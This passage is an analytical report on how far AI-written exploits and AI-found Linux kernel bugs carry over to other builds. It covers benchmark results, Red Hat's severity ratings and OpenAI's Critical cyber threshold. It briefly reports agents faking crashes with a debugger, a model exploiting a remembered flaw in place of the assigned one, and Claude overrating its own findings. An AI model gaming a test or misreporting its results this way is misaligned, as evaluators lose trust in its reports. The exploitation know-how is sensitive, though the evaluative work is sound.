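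Nearly all the successful attempts behind the 72% rate used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from, so the rate is not the share of flaws it could exploit. Anthropic therefore ran the test again without crashes from those two. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview used four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

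Removing the two flaws unexpectedly improved the score of a weaker model, Sonnet 4.6. After reading a few of its transcripts, Anthropic suggests that the model had recognised the two flaws as promising, failed to exploit them and neglected the others, but looked further once the two were removed. A model's score could therefore change from one version of the software to the next, even if both versions contain the flaws it can exploit, because the score can also depend on which other flaws are present.

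The 181 successes show that Mythos Preview could repeatedly exploit Firefox 147's JavaScript engine under these conditions. They come from a handful of flaws in one version, so they are not 181 independent pieces of evidence about other versions. Mozilla fixed the flaws in Firefox 148, so exploits for them should fail there.

The test had no process sandbox, so the 181 successes do not include escaping one. This limits what the result means for users, but it does not show that the model is unable to escape one. Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview wrote a web browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped the browser's sandboxes.

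### Exploits built from patches

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how quickly Anthropic's models can turn a published fix into an exploit. Attackers use such exploits against people who have not yet installed the fix. They used 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, and gave each model three attempts per flaw at each stage.

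| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| PoC for a Firefox flaw | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Exploit for a Firefox flaw | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| PoC for a Windows flaw | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Exploit for a Windows flaw | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Opus 4.8 is newer than any of the Claude models in the first results from ExploitGym and ExploitBench. It was much better than older public models at writing PoCs, but far behind Mythos Preview at turning them into exploits. AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores show what was possible in spring 2026.

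The Firefox test gave the model two builds of the JavaScript engine, one from the release before the fix and one from the release with it. An exploit counted only if it read a secret file on the older build and failed to do so on the newer one. This helps confirm that an exploit uses the intended flaw, but it doesn't test portability, because an exploit must fail on the newer build to count. The team did not report running any of the eight exploits on another vulnerable version. As in the earlier Firefox test, they ran the engine outside the full browser.

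The team also measured how consistently the three best models could write a PoC by giving each model 50 attempts per Firefox flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on one flaw each. These results don't measure how reliably each PoC works when it is run again. A model could succeed in all 50 attempts with PoCs that crash the engine only half the time, as long as each one worked during grading.

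For Windows, the agent developed its exploit on a virtual machine running the exact vulnerable build of Windows Server 2025. To grade the exploit, Xiao and colleagues recompiled it and ran it as an ordinary user on a fresh virtual machine. They counted it as a success if that user gained full control of the system. A language model then ran the exploit again and checked for cheating or the use of a different flaw.

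Testing on a fresh machine catches exploits that depend on changes the model made to its own machine, as some did in Praetorian's FreeBSD tests. The fresh machine also starts with newly randomised kernel addresses, so an address copied from the development machine should be wrong. But it runs the same Windows build, so success there shows only that the exploit works on a second copy of the system it was written for.

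Unlike an ordinary server, the development machine was also set to crash immediately when a program triggered a memory error. This makes flaws easier to detect, but an exploit's behaviour may depend on the setting. It is unclear from the account whether the fresh machine had the same setting.

A result for one Windows build may apply to more machines than a result for one Linux build. Microsoft compiles the Windows kernel itself, so computers with the same version and updates run the same copy, while Linux distributors each compile their own. An exploit that works on one fully described Windows build could therefore work unchanged on many computers, if their hardware and settings do not interfere.

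Xiao and colleagues go further and conclude that anyone who has not yet installed a fix now faces a much larger threat. Speed is the best-supported part of that claim. Mythos Preview completed its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, and its eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. But not every unpatched computer runs the build immediately before the fix. Some are several months behind, and others run a different edition of Windows, so an attacker may need to adapt the exploit to reach them. Shehada and Qian's Android experiment suggests that adaptation can be cheap, but neither the Firefox nor the Windows test measured it.

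### What each test varies

None of these studies reports running a finished exploit on a second version that still had the flaw. They vary the following conditions instead:

| Test | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, main test | The flaw and the model | One build per flaw, defences off, one attempt of up to two hours |
| ExploitGym, re-run | Defences are on, and the agent tries the task again | Source version of each target; only tasks the model had already solved |
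| ExploitBench | Memory layout and secret values in each of three runs; extra prompts in one version of the test | One V8 build per flaw, defences on, up to 300 turns per attempt |
| Anthropic's Firefox 147 test | The crash that the model starts from; whether the two most useful flaws are included | JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, no process sandbox |
| Firefox patches | Whether the build has the flaw or the fix | The vulnerable build for each flaw, JavaScript engine only |
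| Windows patches | The virtual machine: one for development, a fresh one for grading | The vulnerable build of Windows Server 2025 for each flaw |

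## How AI-found bugs fare when distributions assess them

Many AI-found bugs are reported to developers without an exploit to try on a second system. These reports usually concern upstream code, and distributors' security teams judge whether each flaw matters to their users. In 2026, Red Hat published its reasoning about five kernel flaws that Nicholas Carlini had found with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

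### Red Hat's view of five kernel flaws

Carlini used a simple script that went through the kernel's source files and asked Claude Code to look for flaws, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev. Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) reports that Carlini told a conference that several of the flaws he had found were remotely exploitable. Red Hat was much less alarmed:

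| Flaw | Red Hat's rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow in the NFS file server | Low | Only the internal network can reach the server by default; the worst outcome is a crash of the server |
| Faulty check in io_uring, an interface for fast input and output | Not a security issue | The worst outcome is an unstable system; Red Hat does not ship the feature that has the flaw |
| Use of freed memory in futexes, which let programs wait for one another | Moderate | The attacker needs an account on the machine; the flaw is hard to trigger; the worst outcome is a kernel crash |
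| Use of freed memory in ksmbd, a file server for Windows's file-sharing protocol | Moderate | Only the internal network can reach the server by default; the attacker has little control over the freed data |
| Mishandled number in ksmbd | Low | The attacker must log in first; default defences such as KASLR get in the way |

The io_uring flaw doesn't affect Red Hat's customers, whatever an attacker could do with it elsewhere, because their systems lack the feature it requires. Default settings are a weaker argument for the safety of NFS servers, because companies set up these servers so that other machines can reach them, and an attacker may already control one of those machines.

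Predictions about what an attacker could achieve are even weaker. Red Hat's article describes no attempt to exploit the flaws, and reading only the source code might have misled Carlini and colleagues about the FreeBSD flaw.

Red Hat also has a commercial interest in the answer, since its article recommends a subscription to Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL). Red Hat concludes that almost none of the bugs can disrupt a service, although it also found that three of the five could crash the kernel or the file server.

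Its doubts about remote attacks are better supported, because even Mythos Preview had not managed to exploit a Linux flaw remotely. "Remotely exploitable" may therefore have meant only that an attacker could trigger the flaws over a network.

### How others rated the same flaws

Red Hat called its ratings initial, and some differ from those in its own database. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31402* (2026), the entry for the NFS flaw, rates it Important, two levels above Low. It lists RHEL 6 through 10 as affected and notes that an attacker might run code on the server, not just crash it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31402 kernel* (2026), the company's tracking record, lists 19 sets of fixes between 23 April and 20 May. As a bug finding, the NFS flaw therefore held up very well on other systems, as Copy Fail did, though nobody has shown an exploit that works on all these RHEL versions.

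Many databases use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines assumptions about how an attack starts and what it achieves into a score of up to 10. Similar scores can come from opposite assumptions. Red Hat scored the NFS flaw 7.8, assuming that the attacker already has an account on the machine and could take full control of it. SUSE scored it 8.2, according to a blog post, *Linux Kernel NFSv4 LOCK Replay Heap Overflow*. SUSE assumed that the attacker needs only network access but could do little more than crash the server.

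The kernel developers write in their description that a remote attacker can trigger the flaw without logging in, which supports SUSE on the first point. Red Hat repeats this description in its entry, next to a score that contradicts it. Tenable, a security company, lists the flaw as critical in its database entry, *CVE-2026-31402*.

Assessors disagree about how much damage the futex flaw could do. In its database entry, *CVE-2026-31554* (2026), Red Hat assumes the worst outcome is a crash. Oracle's *CVE-2026-31554* (2026) gives the same score, but Oracle derives its distribution from Red Hat's, so the two ratings may not be independent. The American standards agency NIST assumes an attacker could take over the machine, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-31554*. Anthropic (2026) likewise says in its public list of findings that the flaw lets an ordinary user gain higher privileges.

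NIST lists the futex flaw only for kernels from version 6.7.1 onwards. RHEL 9 uses a kernel derived from version 5.14, so it would be vulnerable only if Red Hat had backported the newer futex code. Whether RHEL 9 is affected matters more to its users than whether the flaw's severity score should be 5.5 or 7.8.

The mishandled number in ksmbd received the widest range of ratings. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-43185*, which collects distributors' ratings, lists it as "unimportant" for Debian and "medium" for SUSE and Ubuntu. OSV's *CVE-2026-43185* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, gives it 9.8 out of 10. That score appears to come from the kernel project, because CVELogic lists the project's identifier beside it. The score assumes the attacker needs no account, but Red Hat's article says the attacker must log in first.

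Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43185* lists RHEL 10 as not affected, so none of this matters for that release. That is a much better reason for calm than the defences the article mentions. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23428*, for a similar ksmbd flaw outside the five, also lists RHEL 8 and 9 as not affected. Red Hat may leave ksmbd out of its kernels, in which case even its Moderate rating for the other ksmbd flaw would be too high.

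There is little evidence for either that Moderate rating or a higher one. Anthropic's page on the flaw, *ANT-2026-14WRNADB · torvalds/linux*, shows that Claude rated it high, but no outside firm or maintainer has rated it. The model found the flaw by reading the code, and nobody had yet triggered it. The page credits Mythos Preview with the discovery, but Red Hat attributes the five flaws to Claude Code with an Opus model.

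The kernel project gave the io_uring flaw a CVE number even though Red Hat did not consider it a security issue. Red Hat's tracking record, *CVE-2026-31484 kernel* (2026), leaves the severity undecided. OSV's *CVE-2026-31484* (2026) rates the flaw high because an attacker might read secret data from the kernel. The two positions are compatible because a flaw can be serious in upstream code and absent from Red Hat's products.

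| Flaw | Red Hat's article | Red Hat's database | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFS | Low | Important (7.8) | SUSE 8.2; Tenable critical |
| io_uring | Not a security issue | Severity left open | OSV 7.1 |
| Futex | Moderate | Moderate (5.5, draft) | Oracle 5.5 (preliminary); NIST 7.8; Anthropic high |
| ksmbd, freed memory | Moderate | – | Claude high |
| ksmbd, mishandled number | Low | RHEL 10 not affected | Debian unimportant; SUSE and Ubuntu medium; OSV 9.8 |

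Red Hat's database rates some of the flaws as more severe than the article does and others as less severe, so the article does not consistently play them down. The general databases mostly give higher scores than the distributors because they have to allow for every build that contains the code. A distribution's own entry is the better guide to whether that distribution contains the code. It is less authoritative on what an attacker could do, because the assessors disagree about that and few of them report tests.

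### Testing a reported flaw with an AI agent

A distributor needs a PoC to test a flaw on its own kernels, and AI reports don't always include one. *Patch-to-PoC* measured how often an agent could write a PoC given only the upstream fix. It used 100 flaws that people had exploited in Google's kernelCTF competition. For each flaw, the researchers built the upstream kernel from the commit just before the fix.

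Every kernel had syzbot's configuration and KASAN, a detector for memory errors. The researchers did not test the PoCs on distribution kernels.

Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent triggered 56 of the flaws in the first run and 52 in the second. Over repeated runs, it triggered 64. Attempts in the first run, including failures, took an average of 19 minutes and cost $4 each. The agent did much worse on race conditions, triggering 7 of 24 in the first run. Without the developers' explanations of the fixes, it triggered only 39 flaws in total.

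All 100 flaws were exploitable, but the agent failed to trigger 44 of them in one run. A distributor who relied on that run to decide which flaws to ignore would have wrongly ignored those 44. Newer models would probably miss fewer.

A distributor also has to test each successful PoC on its own kernel, since most of syzbot's PoCs failed on distributions when Zou and colleagues tested them. PoCs for kernelCTF flaws should carry over better, since people had already exploited these flaws on Google's competition systems, but *Patch-to-PoC* does not measure whether they do.

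The obstacles also differ between test kernels and locked-down systems. In 29 of the 44 failed attempts in the first run, the agent had set breakpoints, which pause the kernel when it reaches a chosen piece of code, and the kernel reached at least one of them each time. In Shehada and Qian's Android experiment, permission restrictions stopped most of the failed attempts. The flaws and models were different, but the comparison suggests that a test kernel can make a flaw look easier to reach than it is for users.

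A crash report can also be misleading. The researchers counted any kernel crash as a success, then checked the first run's successes by hand. In four cases, the agent had caused a crash unrelated to the flaw by using the debugger to change the kernel's memory or call its functions directly. The researchers counted these as failures, but a maintainer who received only the crash log might not have noticed the problem.

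### Why a shipped kernel may not crash

KASAN keeps a record of which memory the kernel may use and checks each access against it. If the kernel reads a value just past the end of a buffer, KASAN reports the error immediately. Distributors normally leave KASAN out of the kernels they ship because the checks slow the system down. Without KASAN, the same read returns whatever lies next in memory, and the kernel may keep running normally.

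The NFS flaw lets an attacker write up to 944 bytes past the end of a buffer. If nothing uses the memory there, the user notices nothing. If the kernel uses the overwritten data, it may crash. If the attacker can choose what is stored there, they may be able to take control. KASAN would report an error in all three cases, so its report shows that the flaw exists but not what an attacker could do with it.

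Even on one build, whether a bug stops the machine can depend on a setting. With the option panic_on_warn, the kernel halts whenever it issues a warning, even if it could have recovered. An ordinary user who can trigger such a warning can therefore stop the machine, while without the option the same action only adds a message to the log. In the slides for his 2026 talk, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who is responsible for the stable kernel releases and belongs to the kernel's security team, recommends turning the option off (Kroah-Hartman, in *LLMs and the kernel security process*).

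A bug that does no harm on today's distributions can still deserve a fix, because distributors may later turn on the feature that contains it, and other users of the upstream code may already have done so. Fixing it can also take little work. The developers fixed the futex flaw by forbidding a combination of options that they had allowed only for a feature they had not yet added. For the ksmbd flaw that nobody had triggered, Carlini wrote a fix of a few lines, and kernel developers accepted it 13 days after his report.

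But every fix takes some work to backport and can cause new problems, as when the fix for Dirty Frag made Fragnesia exploitable. So a distributor that doesn't ship the affected code has good reason to deal with other flaws first.

### What kernel maintainers say about AI reports

Kernel maintainers changed their view of AI reports in early 2026. Kroah-Hartman told a journalist in March that the security team used to receive "AI slop", meaning obviously wrong or low-quality reports (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*). He said this had changed about a month before the interview and that the reports were now good and real (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to the daily.dev summary, the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day.

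"Real" here means that the report describes an actual bug, even if that bug threatens few systems. In *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Kroah-Hartman calls the recent flaws "very minor" because few systems still have untrusted users. This is a fair point about flaws that require an account, such as the futex one. It applies less to web hosts, which rent accounts to strangers, and to any machine where an attacker has already broken into an ordinary program and wants root access.

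Kroah-Hartman's talk is also more critical of the models than the March interview. He writes on one slide that even the best models are "still wrong ¼ the time". He stresses that the talk is his personal opinion, and the slide doesn't give the number of answers he checked or the kind of task they came from. The figure is therefore an experienced maintainer's estimate, not the share of bug reports that the kernel team rejects.

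Another slide describes an unnamed person's three-day search of 200 targets, which cost $10,000 and produced 108 "verified critical findings", or about $93 each. The slide doesn't name the targets or whoever verified the findings, so readers can't tell how many of them would matter on a distribution.

In response, the kernel's security team has started writing down its threat model, which states what kinds of attack the kernel should withstand. This could help reporters recognise bugs that only someone with root privileges can trigger. The team now also asks reporters to inform the maintainers of the affected code and propose a draft fix.

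Kroah-Hartman advises administrators to deny untrusted users the permission to change network settings. The CentOS exploit and both of Anthropic's detailed Linux exploits needed that permission, so denying it could make many network flaws unreachable for ordinary users. This would be particularly useful now because, according to the summary of his talk, most of the new reports concern the networking code.

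Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel* reports that Torvalds described AI-found bugs as "short-term pain" with long-term benefits. He estimated that the last two kernel releases contained about 20% more changes than earlier ones, but that figure includes new features as well as fixes.

The number of official CVE entries has grown much faster. *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, a post about a slide that Kroah-Hartman shared before a conference in September 2026, reports that releases up to 6.19 fixed about 500 CVEs each, while releases since 7.0 have fixed more than 1,000. The post attributes the rise to AI, but the counts don't separate AI-found flaws from others. They also don't show how much more dangerous any distribution has become, because the kernel project assigns CVEs to bugs that may be harmless on most systems.

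### How many reports turn out to be valid

The largest public count comes from Anthropic's dashboard, which covers its models' findings in open-source software of all kinds. It gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
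| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed upstream | 629 |

The firms reproduce each issue before they judge it, and they rejected 367 findings, about 6% of those they reviewed. But they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes findings that look severe, so the other 83% could contain a larger share of false reports. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without the firms' review.

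"Valid" is also a broad category. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, some of them in code that users cannot normally reach. The 94% rate therefore shows that the models' findings are usually real bugs, but a valid finding can still pose no risk on any common distribution.

The 629 fixes are better evidence that maintainers took a finding seriously, but they aren't evidence about the findings still waiting. They make up about 12% of the reports, and the other 88% were not necessarily rejected. The number of reports from Anthropic has grown faster than many projects can handle. The total was 1,596 in May 2026 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*) and had more than tripled by November.

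VulnCheck found 18 published findings that maintainers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. The flaws were real, but the reports did not help users who had installed the latest version. In a separate analysis, VulnCheck notes Anthropic's acknowledgment that Claude rated its findings as more severe than outside reviewers did. An evaluator should therefore give little weight to a severity rating given only by the model that found the flaw.

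None of these counts measures how many AI-found flaws affect a given distribution. Of the five that Red Hat assessed, at least two do not affect RHEL 10. One involves an io_uring feature that Red Hat does not ship, and Red Hat lists the release as unaffected by the other, the mishandled number in ksmbd. Five flaws are too few to give a general rate, and Red Hat chose them because they had attracted attention. For many flaws, Red Hat's database records which of its releases are affected, so someone could calculate the rate for a much larger set by looking up every kernel flaw on Anthropic's list.

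## How to judge a claim that rests on one target build

One success proves that a build can be exploited, even if the same exploit fails on other systems, and that is reason enough for the build's distributor to fix the flaw. Claims about other builds need more evidence. How much more depends mainly on how many builds the tester tried and how they chose them.

### What an unbroken run of successes can support

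If an exploit's true success rate is p, the chance that it works in all n test runs is p^n. Statisticians commonly reject a rate if it would produce n straight successes less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate they cannot reject is 0.05^(1/n), called the one-sided 95% lower bound. STAR Labs reports ten successful runs on CentOS 9, which gives a lower bound of 74%.

A tester can apply the same formula to builds by counting each build once. The result is a lower bound on *coverage*, the share of builds in a defined group on which the exploit works.

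| Successes without a failure | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The 5% for a single build is the lowest coverage that one success cannot rule out, not an estimate of the share of builds the exploit works on. To support a claim of 90% coverage, an exploit has to work on 29 out of 29 builds, or on 45 out of 46.

These bounds hold only if the tester picks the builds at random. Exploit developers usually choose a build that suits them and change the exploit until it works there, so a success on that build provides almost no evidence about coverage. The CentOS result gives a lower bound of 74% for reliability on one laptop, but no lower bound for coverage.

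An evaluator may still be able to guess whether an exploit shown on one build will work on others. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, published exploits worked unchanged on about half of the other affected kernels. An exploit for a logic flaw should do better than one that depends on memory layout. But such a guess is based on other exploits, so the evaluator should call it a prediction.

### Why more runs cannot replace more builds

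Runs of an exploit on the same build tend to end the same way, so each additional run adds little information about other builds. Testers may still be tempted to present many runs as broad evidence, because they can run an exploit a hundred times on one machine in an afternoon, while each new build takes work to set up.

The effective sample size expresses this as a number. It is the number of fully independent runs that would give an equally precise estimate of the average success rate across builds:

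effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per build, and r is the correlation within a build. If the build makes no difference to the outcome, r is 0 and every run counts in full. If all runs on a build end the same way, r is 1 and only the number of builds counts. An exploit that works nine times out of ten on half of all builds and never on the other half has an r of about 0.8.

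With that value, the same 100 runs can be worth very different amounts:

| Builds | Runs per build | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 24 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

Running the test a thousand times on each of the five builds would barely raise the effective sample size above 6.2. If all 100 runs across the five builds succeeded, a tester who treated them as independent would report a lower bound of 97%. Using the effective sample size instead gives about 62%, but this requires a value for r, which the tester cannot estimate if no runs fail. Counting each build once is the cautious choice and gives 55%.

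Builds can also resemble one another. Two successive updates of the same Ubuntu kernel share most of their code and settings, so an exploit that works on one will probably work on the other. The same formula applies, with distributions in place of builds and builds in place of runs. If r is 0.5, thirty builds, ten from each of three distributions, provide about as much information as five or six independent builds.

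It is still worth running the exploit a few times on each build, because a single failure may be bad luck. An exploit that works half the time fails five runs in a row only about 3% of the time. Repeating runs with new memory layouts, as ExploitBench does, is useful for the same reason and has the same limit.

### A test on builds that the developers have not seen

The test begins with a list of the builds the claim covers. The list might be the default kernels of all releases that five named distributors support on a given day, running on ordinary PCs, with the attacker starting from an ordinary user account. Without such a list, a percentage has no clear meaning.

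Public databases do not reliably show which of these builds have the flaw. *KernJC* (2024), a study of how to recreate known kernel flaws, reports that the version ranges in online databases are occasionally wrong and that many flaws cannot be reproduced on a kernel with default settings. Its program uses the patch to identify the vulnerable versions, then works out which options the flaw needs. Switching on those options helps researchers study a flaw, but in a test of coverage it would produce kernels that few people use and make the exploit seem more portable than it is.

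The tester must also decide whether to count builds or machines. If one build runs on half of all servers and 20 others share the rest, an exploit that works only on the first covers one of the 21 builds but half of the machines. Sampling builds with equal probability measures coverage of builds, while sampling them in proportion to their use measures coverage of machines. Coverage of machines is more relevant to risk, but measuring it requires data on how many machines run each build.

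Next, the developers hand over the finished exploit, and someone else draws the test builds at random only after the handover. The tester runs the unedited exploit several times on a fresh copy of each build. This stage measures how portable the exploit is without changes.

For builds where the exploit failed, a person or a model then tries to adapt it within a fixed budget, such as $200 and 12 hours per build. Each attempt should start from the original exploit, because if later attempts can draw on earlier repairs, the result depends on the order of the builds. A real attacker would reuse earlier repairs, so a second series in which notes carry over from one build to the next would give a better estimate of an attacker's costs.

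Finally, the tester sorts the failures by cause, because a kernel without the flaw should be counted separately from one on which the budget ran out.

### What a claim should report

Readers can judge a claim about an exploit if it includes:

- the exact build, with the distributor's package version, the configuration and the type of processor
- the settings that affect an attacker, such as whether ordinary users may create user namespaces
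- the access the attacker starts with, and what counts as success
- the defences that were on, and any that the tester switched off
- the number of runs, failures and crashes
- every build on which anyone tried the exploit, and how they chose it
- every change made for a particular build, with its cost
- the number of flaws and attempts behind the published result
- what the model did and what people did
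- who checked the result, and on whose machine

Most of these items take one line each. The configuration is long but can go in an attached file. Records of unsuccessful builds and attempts are the hardest to get, because developers often don't keep them.

### From one machine to most distributions

The wording of a claim should match the evidence. The following scale gives the least evidence that would support each claim:

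| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| It works on one machine | One success on a machine that the claim fully describes |
| It works on one build | Repeated successes on fresh copies of the build, including on a machine that the developers did not use |
| It works on one release of a distribution | Successes on several held-out kernel updates of that release |
| It works on several distributions | Success on a held-out build of each distribution that the claim names |
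| It works on most supported distributions | A random sample from a published list of supported releases, with a lower bound above 50% |

Each claim also needs the words "unchanged" or "after adaptation". Otherwise, an exploit that needed a week of repairs on each system would look as portable as one that needed none.

Five randomly chosen releases are enough to support the last claim if the exploit works on all of them, and eight are enough if it fails on one. The difficult part is choosing them at random, because developers prefer to test systems they already have.

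The CentOS exploit supports only the first claim, because nobody else ran it. Copy Fail comes close to supporting the fourth, because it worked unchanged on current releases from four distributors. However, its developers chose those releases and did not say that they had held any back for testing. Theori claims that the script works on essentially all distributions since 2017. That is broader than any claim on the scale, and testing it would require a sample that includes old releases.

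### An invented claim

Suppose a company announces that its AI agent has written a "reliable root exploit for Linux", which succeeded in 20 of 20 runs on an Ubuntu 24.04 server.

The announcement names a distribution and gives a number of runs, which is more than many real announcements do. It omits the kernel package, the settings, the account from which the attack started and the number of flaws the agent had tried before, and it mentions no other build. The 20 runs support a reliability of at least 86% on that server. They provide no lower bound on coverage of other Linux systems, because the agent developed the exploit on that server.

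An independent tester then draws 30 releases at random from a list of all that the major distributors support, installs the default kernel of each, and allows $200 per build for adaptation:

| Result | Builds | What it means for the build |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit worked unchanged | 8 | At risk from anyone who has the exploit |
| It worked after adaptation | 7 | At risk from anyone who can spend up to $200 |
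| The budget ran out | 5 | Perhaps at risk from someone who spends more |
| An ordinary user could not reach the flaw | 4 | Protected as long as nobody changes the settings |
| The flaw was absent | 6 | Safe from this flaw |

These results produce four different success rates, shown here with their lower bounds:

| Builds counted | Unchanged | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 27% (at least 14%) | 50% (at least 34%) |
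| The 20 on which an ordinary user could reach the flaw | 40% (at least 22%) | 75% (at least 54%) |

All four figures are correct, but a company seeking attention would quote 75%, and a distributor trying to reassure users would quote 27%. The test supports the claim that an attacker with $200 to spend can exploit most supported releases on which the flaw is reachable. It does not support the broader claim of "most supported distributions", because the lower bound for all 30 builds is 34% even after adaptation. The true bounds are somewhat lower, because some of the 30 releases come from the same distributor and are similar.

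### Does portability matter for risk?

An attacker who targets one organisation needs an exploit that works on that organisation's systems. If the attacker knows the build, they can install a copy and prepare the exploit there. The exploit's reliability on that build then matters more to them than whether it works on others. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt, which is why exploit buyers and sellers want stable exploits.

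An exploit's low coverage would hardly hinder an attacker with no particular target, who can choose a victim to fit the exploit. If an exploit works at 10% of organisations, independently of one another, and the attacker tries 50 of them, the chance that it works at least once is 99.5%.

Adaptation makes coverage even less important. In Shehada and Qian's Android experiment, moving an exploit to another build cost $124 on average. An attacker pays this once per build, however many machines run it, so versions for 50 builds would cost about $6,200 at that price and might work on millions of devices. Adaptation may cost more outside the laboratory, but it may still be cheap enough that a defender isn't safe just because an exploit "only works on CentOS".

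But the example of the 50 organisations also shows why coverage matters. The attacker almost certainly breaks in somewhere, yet on average 45 of the 50 organisations are safe from this exploit. An estimate of total damage depends on whether 45 organisations are safe or only 5, and so does an administrator's choice of which ten flaws out of a hundred to fix this week.

The range of builds an exploit works on matters most for attacks that spread without a person's help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes in its threat model an exploit that could spread from machine to machine across a widely used system. Such an attack stops at any build where the exploit fails, unless the attacker has prepared versions for other builds or can have a model adapt the exploit as it spreads.

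The disagreement therefore arises because people want to estimate different things. One success on one build is strong evidence that a capable attacker could break into a system running that build, and fair evidence that they could break into similar systems with some extra work. It is poor evidence of how many systems are in danger. If further experiments show that adapting an exploit takes little work on ordinary Linux distributions as well as on Android, the share of builds it works on after adaptation will be the more useful measure, and the share it works on unchanged will mainly indicate how much time defenders have.

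### What OpenAI's Critical threshold requires

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model can reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. In a plainer description of High, OpenAI mentions working remote exploits for unknown flaws in "well-defended systems", without requiring many of them.

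A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when it has received only a general goal.

According to the framework, the wording is strict because a single person could cause a catastrophe if a model could produce exploits for all software.

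The word "many" in the first condition refers to the breadth of the model's abilities, not the portability of any one exploit. A model could meet the condition by writing 20 exploits for 20 different systems, even if each worked on only one build. A single exploit that worked on every Linux distribution would show little about the model's performance against other systems, so portability tests can't replace trying the model on many targets. The condition also sets no number for "many", so two careful evaluators could disagree about the same results.

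OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. By 1 September, the company believed Astra had reached it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This second post repeats both conditions almost word for word. It omits the 2025 requirement that the model be "tool-augmented", but its explanation assumes "the right tools and access", so little seems to have changed. The explanation also mentions exploits made "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than "without human intervention".

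OpenAI gives four main pieces of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench's 41 V8 flaws.
- On 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, it ran its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two unknown flaws.
- It found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an exploit that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer.
- It found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and went from an ordinary user account to root.

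The first two results come from a single program. OpenAI also suspects that the perfect score is too high, because Astra may have encountered the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the given flaw and instead exploited a different known flaw that it recalled. The 20 newer flaws remove most of this concern because they became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. But they don't test Astra on a new system, so the evidence for "many" systems comes mainly from the browser and the operating system.

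According to the system card, experts supervised those two tests for safety and did not give Astra ideas. The first browser exploit took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build lacked some of the defences in the public version. At their request, Astra spent another 12 hours adapting the exploit to the official stable release. This shows that an exploit can be adapted to a better-defended build, and that even specialists can easily test the wrong one. The operating system exploit took Astra less than 12 hours. *Path to Astra* says it combined several flaws, while the system card says it used one.

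OpenAI chose the two systems itself, so its two successes don't establish a lower bound on the success rate for hardened systems in general. If the systems had been chosen at random, that bound would be 22%. The system card also mentions "several" such evaluations but describes results for only two targets, so the number of attempts is unclear.

Other tests cover more targets, but with weaker defences. In OpenAI's new internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 software components, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol, and all but one of the flaws in the test were previously unknown. OpenAI says its own security does not depend on these components, because other layers of defence surround them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on current software and devices, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the successful attacks in Irregular's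 tests was on a fully hardened target.

Irregular's cases also show that some results carry over to other systems better than others. A flaw that Astra found in a widely used database was present in several release lines, including the latest. An exploit for a common browser worked only because the browser's sandbox was switched off for the test. On an ordinary installation, an attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

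Astra succeeded against hardened systems in OpenAI's tests but not in Irregular's. These results do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Neither names its targets, so outsiders cannot compare them.

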